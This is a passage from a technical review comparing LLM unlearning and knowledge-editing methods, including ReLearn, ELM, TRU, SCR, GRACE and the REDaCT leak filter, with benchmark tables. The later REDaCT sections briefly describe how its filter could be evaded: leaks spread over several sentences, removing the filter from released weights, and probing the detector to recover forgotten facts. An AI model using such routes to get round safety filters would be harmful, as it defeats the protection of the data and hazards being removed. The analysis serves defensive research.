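| Benchmark | Method | Forgotten | Fluency | Relevance | Retained |
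|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowUnDo | Original | 2% | 4.90 | 4.74 | 98% |
| KnowUnDo | NPO with answer loss | 99% | 1.12 | 1.09 | 45% |
| KnowUnDo | NPO with matching loss | 82% | 4.65 | 3.49 | 35% |
| KnowUnDo | ReLearn | 88% | 4.94 | 4.10 | 74% |
| TOFU | Original | 3% | 4.88 | 4.32 | 94% |
| TOFU | NPO with answer loss | 100% | 1.25 | 1.04 | 54% |
| TOFU | NPO with matching loss | 68% | 3.76 | 3.15 | 35% |
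| TOFU | ReLearn | 81% | 4.76 | 3.55 | 98% |

ReLearn gave the best balance, but 12% of its KnowUnDo answers and 19% of its TOFU answers did not count as forgotten. It retained much more on TOFU, which reuses the training questions, than on KnowUnDo, which asks new ones, so the high TOFU retention score may overstate how well the retain losses protect answers to other questions. NPO's results also show that whether replies are readable can depend on the choice of retain loss.

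ReLearn's scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. NPO's scores fell by about one point on each, even though its replies on the forget set were mostly gibberish. The original model solved only 19% of the GSM8K problems, so these results are weak evidence about strong reasoning models.

ReLearn and AltPO measure different things, which may explain why ReLearn seems to contradict AltPO's finding that new answers alone don't make a model forget. Xu and colleagues check what the model writes, while Mekala and colleagues compare the probabilities it assigns to true and false answers with those assigned by a model that never saw the data. A model could learn to write vague replies and still assign "Tartu" a much higher probability than "Riga".

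### Training the model to write like a novice

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) aims to remove a whole subject, such as hazardous biology, and uses the model's own knowledge to define the new answer. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, calculate each next token's probability three times: normally, after a prompt that presents the writer as an expert, and after one that presents the writer as a novice. The target is

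new probability ∝ normal probability × (novice probability / expert probability)^η

where η sets the strength of the change. Here is an invented case with η = 1 and the text "Maren Tilvik was born in".

| Next token | Normal | Expert | Novice | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Riga | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| a | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The most likely continuation is now something general, such as "a small town". The erase loss trains the model to match these new probabilities, and a second loss preserves its behaviour on other text. For smaller models, a third loss trains the model on whole passages generated from the new probabilities, because the erase loss alone could leave the model's output incoherent.

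The researchers measured fluency with reverse perplexity, which is the perplexity of the unlearned model's text under a different model. Guessing would score 25% on the WMDP questions.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
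| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | RMU | 46.2% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | ELM | 32.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 82.7% | 80.8% | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ELM | 33.1% | 78.4% | 4.8 |

ELM removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU on Llama3-8B-Instruct and preserved more general knowledge. It also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where the biology score fell from 82.4% to 33.7%. For models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the text was about as fluent without the third loss as with it.

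It is less certain that ELM leaves a model more fluent than RMU does. It did on Zephyr-7B, but on Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMU's text had a lower reverse perplexity than even the original model's. Mekala and colleagues found that this measure can favour meaningless repetition, so RMU's low figure may not mean its text was fluent. For the same reason, ELM's figures are hard to interpret without reading the text.

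### Training the model to reason before it refuses

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, argue that a bare "I don't know" doesn't teach a model which questions to refuse. Their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), uses a DeepSeek reasoning model to write a trace and a refusal for each forget-set example. The refusal explains itself and offers a harmless alternative. Training minimises

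−log p(trace and refusal) + α × (log p(forget text) − λ log p(retain text))

The first part teaches the new response. The second part is gradient ascent with an answer loss, and α = 0.1 keeps it weak.

A DeepSeek model also scored the results from 0 to 10. The table shows scores for Zephyr-7B after it had to forget hazardous biology. The last three columns come from MMLU questions that Zephyr-7B should still answer.

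| Method | Clear rejection | Helpfulness | Readability | Specificity | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0.19 | 5.53 | 3.45 | 3.64 |
| NPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.71 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| RMU | 2.89 | 0.01 | 7.15 | 6.42 | 5.86 |
| TRU | 6.56 | 7.75 | 7.13 | 2.56 | 2.88 |

TRU produced far clearer refusals than the other methods. The average of the last three columns barely changed, from 4.21 to 4.19, but only because readability rose. Specificity fell by 26% and logic by 21%, so the retained answers became easier to read but less informative. These scores should be treated with some caution. RMU's ordinary answers scored almost twice as high for specificity as the original model's, and RMU should not cause such an improvement. DeepSeek also both wrote the training examples and judged the results, which could favour TRU.

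The reasoning traces did reduce excessive refusal. Without them, the average score for handling hazardous questions rose from 7.01 to 8.99, but the average for retained questions fell from 4.19 to 2.87, apparently because the model had learned to refuse too much. TRU's refusals also carried over when the hazardous questions were translated into Spanish or Russian, with the score falling by less than half a point.

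The TOFU result is harder to interpret. Liao and colleagues say they measured unlearning on TOFU's questions about real authors, which the benchmark uses to test knowledge a model should keep. If that is accurate, the unlearning score of 7.00 rewards the model for refusing questions it should have answered.

### Forgetting some words and keeping others

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of every word in an old answer, including the ordinary ones. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, separate "unwanted words", which carry the target information, from "general words". They either ask ChatGPT to mark the words or hide each word in turn and have a smaller model, DistilBERT, predict it. With the second method, they label a word general if DistilBERT predicts it correctly.

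Take the sentence "Maren Tilvik was born in Tartu, a university city in Estonia." A sensible labelling marks "Tartu", "university" and "Estonia" as unwanted and the other eight words as general. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

Forget loss = −(2/β) log σ(β × average of (z₀ − z)) over the unwanted words

Preservation loss = −log p(general words)

z is the model's score for an unwanted word before the software converts scores to probabilities, and z₀ is the original model's score for the same word. The forget loss pushes down the scores of the three unwanted words, and the push weakens as they fall. With β = 1, the push is 1 at the start and about 0.04 once the average score has dropped by 4. The preservation loss keeps "was born in" likely, so the model can still form the sentence.

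This doesn't determine what the model says instead. With the probabilities from the earlier gradient-ascent example, lowering only the score for "Tartu" would eventually raise the probability of "Estonia" from 0.12 to 0.60, so the answer would be fluent but still reveal the country.

The DistilBERT labels could make this worse. "Estonia" is easy to guess after "Tartu, a university city in", so the software might label it as general and train the model to keep it.

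When a model had to forget 10 authors from the TOFU benchmark, NPO reduced its general ability from 0.76 to 0.11. Restricting NPO to the unwanted words still reduced general ability by 74%, because the general words became less likely too. Zhou and colleagues report that the full method preserved more than 85% of general ability with 2 or 10 authors to forget, and 70% with 20.

The method worked poorly on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles and books. Without a retain loss, Llama-2 7B's score on retained news fell from 54.6 to zero, so preserving ordinary words did not preserve other facts. With a retain loss, that score was 43.7, but the score for facts from the forgotten articles fell only from 63.7 to 54.7. A model trained without those articles scored 31.7.

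### Does a coherent answer mean that the knowledge has gone?

A coherent answer shows that the model can still write about the subject, but it may also still have the knowledge it was meant to forget. It might refuse to answer while still holding the fact, or state the fact in different words, as in the earlier example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that suppressed knowledge can sometimes return, even after a model is trained to answer "I don't know."

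Coherence still has some value for privacy. Mekala and colleagues point out that gibberish about one person can reveal that the model once had data about them. A refusal that appears only for Maren Tilvik could suggest the same thing.

Refusals can also inflate forgetting scores. *GONE* describes a method with a nearly perfect score that refused 71.5% of the time. The paper presents its own method's refusal rate of zero as confirmation that the knowledge is gone, but a model that invents a new birthplace never refuses either. The paper's broader test is more informative because it also covers paraphrases, reversed questions and chains of inference. For Tilvik, an engineer could ask which novelists were born in Tartu, or which country's passport she could have held as a child. If the model answered correctly more often than a model without the data would by guessing, that would show that some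 of the knowledge remains.

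## Is it safer to leave the weights alone?

Leaving the weights alone is usually safer for correcting facts. In tests by Ren and colleagues, an unedited model that received new facts in its prompt answered better than any edited model. Removing information without changing the weights is harder, because everything the model learned is still in them.

An engineer can put facts into the prompt, store edits in a separate memory, or intervene while the model is writing.

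### Putting the fact in the prompt

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, propose a method called selective contextual reasoning (SCR). It has four steps.

1. **Store the fact.** The engineer adds "Maren Tilvik was born in Turku" to a collection of texts.
2. **Search.** When a question arrives, a search program finds the stored texts that match it best.
3. **Check relevance.** The language model reads these texts and judges whether they bear on the question.
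4. **Answer.** If they do, the model receives the texts along with the question. Otherwise it receives only the question.

If Tilvik turns out to have been born in Oulu, the engineer replaces one sentence. The model can also combine that sentence with what it already knows, such as which country Oulu is in.

The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct performed after the full series of ZsRE edits.

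| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.70 | 2.40 | 14.26 | 3.68 | 5.76 |
| SCR | 84.40 | 75.56 | 16.03 | 46.41 | 55.60 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.49 | 55.50 | 8.38 | 8.56 | 35.48 |
| GRACE | 60.34 | 2.69 | 10.91 | 3.33 | 19.32 |

SCR leads AlphaEdit most in portability. It also had the highest average score on WikiData-counterfact (59.14, against 18.12 for GRACE and 16.39 for AlphaEdit) and on a reasoning model edited with ZsRE facts (60.19, against 24.16 for AlphaEdit).

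The comparison has two weaknesses. All three of SCR's inventors co-wrote the paper by Ren and colleagues, although it presents SCR as a reference baseline rather than a direct competitor. The test also favors retrieval, because the store contained a clear statement of every edited fact. A real collection may have gaps or contradictory texts.

Ren and colleagues got stronger evidence that weight edits do harm when they added retrieved facts to the prompts of edited models. After the full series of edits, AlphaEdit with retrieval scored 81.9 on reliability, close to the 84.4 for retrieval alone, but only 26.8 on portability, compared with 46.4 for retrieval alone. The edits apparently made the model worse at reasoning from the texts in its prompt or at judging which texts were relevant.

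### Retrieval has side effects too

SCR becomes less reliable as it stores more facts. In one test with three retrieved texts per question, reliability fell from 95% with 100 stored facts to 86% with 1,000. With five texts, it fell from 97% to 91%. The model hasn't changed, so the search probably misses the right text more often.

Retrieved text can also make correct answers wrong. On WikiData-counterfact, SCR lowered locality from 29.68 to 11.63 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 31.87 to 22.21 in Mistral-7B-Instruct, though only from 30.19 to 28.43 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This test is difficult for a retrieval system. For example, one edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, and the locality questions ask for his mother's name and for his country of citizenship "which is not Syria". A search will probably return the Syrian fact for both questions, and the model has to ignore it.

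Ren and colleagues also checked how often answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, word for word. After sequential editing, the figure was 46% for SCR, 100% for GRACE and 1% for AlphaEdit. When SCR sends only the question, the model should repeat its old answer exactly, so SCR probably added text to more than half of these questions. This interference affects only prompts that receive unsuitable text, whereas a damaged weight matrix affects every prompt.

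SCR's main drawback is that it answers more slowly. With 100 stored facts, it took 1.67 seconds per question, compared with 0.83 seconds for the model edited with AlphaEdit. Part of the delay comes from the relevance check, which the model has to finish before it starts to answer. But adding a fact to SCR's store took almost no time, while each AlphaEdit edit took 14.07 seconds.

AlphaEdit would need about 563 seconds of computation in advance to correct the publisher's forty dates. SCR would need an extra 0.84 seconds for every question, including those unrelated to the corrections, so its total would pass AlphaEdit's after about 670 questions. A busy service would soon reach that number, and the publisher would be accepting slower replies in exchange for accuracy.

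### Why GRACE misses paraphrases

GRACE keeps its edits in a codebook, a list of entries attached to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that the edited question produces at that layer, and the value is a replacement hidden state that leads to the new answer. If a new question produces a hidden state within a key's radius, GRACE substitutes the value. Otherwise, the model runs as it would have without the edit.

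Suppose "Where was Maren Tilvik born?" has the key (1, 0) and a radius of 0.5. Asking the same question again produces the same hidden state, at distance 0, so the lookup succeeds. "What is Tilvik's birthplace?" might produce (0.2, 0.9), which is about 1.2 away, so the model would still answer Tartu. An unrelated question at (0.9, −0.7) is about 0.7 away, so a radius wide enough to include the paraphrase would also include that question.

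The results in the table are consistent with this. GRACE recalled 60.34% of the edits when the wording was the same, but it scored 2.69 on paraphrases, barely above the unedited model's 2.40. He and colleagues measured the distances in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that GRACE's standard radius was too small to connect paraphrases with the original questions. Widening it to 15 helped only marginally. They conclude that a single token's hidden state doesn't carry enough information to group questions by meaning.

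The same weakness probably explains why GRACE scored zero in Yang and colleagues' tests when an instruction came before the question. The extra words would have changed the hidden state and made the lookup fail.

WISE, which keeps edits in additional parameters, also has to recognise when an edit applies. It uses a router to send each token to either the edited or the original parameters. He et al. found that only about 30% of tokens reached the correct set. SCR makes the same decision by comparing texts and letting the model read them, which worked much better in these tests.

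### How REDaCT cuts out a leak

SCR and GRACE supply new facts, whereas REDaCT is designed to keep a reasoning model from revealing facts it has already learned. Maccoby and Wang prepare two components in advance and leave the model's weights unchanged.

The first component is a leak detector, a small classifier with 125 million parameters. It reads one sentence of the reasoning trace at a time, together with the question and up to two earlier sentences, and estimates whether the sentence reveals information the model is supposed to forget. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the leaking sentences used to train the detector.

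The second component is a corrective embedding, a series of 16 vectors that take the place of ordinary token vectors in the model's input. Training adjusts only these vectors, to minimise

L(refusal) + max(0, 5 − L(leak)) + max(0, L(retained) − 1)

Each L measures how improbable a continuation is after the corrective vectors.

- L(refusal) is for text that ends the trace and says the model doesn't know.
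- L(leak) is for the original leaking text. This term makes the leak less likely until L reaches 5, and then stops. If L is an average per token, each token then has a typical probability of about 0.7%.
- L(retained) is for a passage from a trace about something the model should remember. This term keeps such text fairly likely, but gives no further reward once L falls to 1.

Gradient ascent has no such stopping point. When Maccoby and Wang lowered the last limit from 1 to 0, the model invented more answers. When they raised it to 3 or above, the model's reasoning collapsed more often.

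When a user asks where Tilvik was born, the system works as follows.

1. The model writes a full trace and an answer.
2. The detector looks for the first leaking sentence, perhaps "She grew up in Tartu."
3. The system deletes that sentence and everything after it, then adds the corrective vectors.
4. The model continues from there, usually with a refusal.
5. The system checks the new trace and repeats the process if necessary, up to three times.
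6. The detector checks the final answer. If it leaks, the system closes the trace, adds the vectors again and has the model write a new answer.

### How well does REDaCT work?

With REDaCT, the 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model gave a coherent refusal to every direct question in all three forget sets, whereas nearly all the replies with R²MU had collapsed. REDaCT kept the utility score within 0.016 of the original 0.787.

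Those direct questions are an easy test, because the corrective vectors were learned from the model's traces for the same questions. Maccoby and Wang therefore had Claude write indirect questions, each covering about three related facts. The model revealed forgotten information in response to every one of them without REDaCT, but none of its final answers did so with REDaCT. The refusal rate with REDaCT was 92.9% for the smallest forget set, 98.4% for the middle one and 100% for the largest.

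The remaining 7.1% of replies in the smallest set collapsed. That set has 40 direct questions, so it probably has about 14 indirect ones, and 7.1% of 14 is one reply. A single failure shows that collapse is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

REDaCT added 5.9% to the total response time on 400 forget-set questions. The detector found a leak in every trace, but one regeneration was always enough, and the refusal that replaced the rest of the trace was short. On questions about the remaining authors, REDaCT added 0.8%. These figures assume the user can wait for the check. A service that displays the trace as the model writes it could show the leak before the system removes it.

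The evidence covers two models, the Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and one kind of data, biographies of invented authors. On the Qwen model, 99.3% of replies were refusals and none collapsed, but utility fell from 0.652 to 0.618. None of the tests involved a user who was trying to evade the detector. Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that the detector may struggle with leaks spread over several sentences, and an attacker could ask for the information in that form.

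Activation steering, which R-MUSE uses for unlearning, changes the model's hidden states during generation instead of cutting its text. In a simple version, the software adds a fixed vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer. For example, adding (−2, 0) to (3, 1) gives (1, 1), which weakens whatever the first number represents. The weights stay the same, but too large a vector could still give later layers hidden states they can't process, as RMU is designed to do.

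### When is it worth changing the weights?

An edited model needs no search, store or detector. This matters when a model has to run offline, or when a delay of almost a second per question is too long. It also matters when the developer hands over only the model file and can't control what other software people run with it.

The strongest reason to change the weights is to delete the facts from them. Maccoby and Wang describe REDaCT as a mitigation, not as deletion from the model's parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the detector and ask about Tilvik again. The detector may also create a smaller risk, because it has learned to recognise the forgotten facts. Someone with access to it could submit "Tilvik was born in Tartu" and "Tilvik was born in Riga" and see which sentence it flags.

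Changing the weights doesn't guarantee deletion either, since an unlearned model may still contain the information and only suppress it in its outputs. But unlearning at least changes the weights, where the information is stored, so its effect carries over to copies of the model.

| Case | Deciding requirement | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that changes, such as a publication date | Can the system look up facts for every question? | If it can, use retrieval. If the model has to work alone, use a method such as AlphaEdit and test the model's own writing after each group of edits. |
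| A request to delete personal information | Must the information leave the weights, or only stop appearing in replies? | If it must leave the weights, retraining without the data is the surest method, and unlearning is a cheaper but less certain one. If only the replies matter, a filter such as REDaCT may be enough. |
| Hazardous knowledge | Can outsiders obtain the weights? | If they can, unlearn the knowledge before release, because they can remove any filter. If the provider keeps the weights, a filter does less damage to the model, but it first needs testing against users who try to evade it. |
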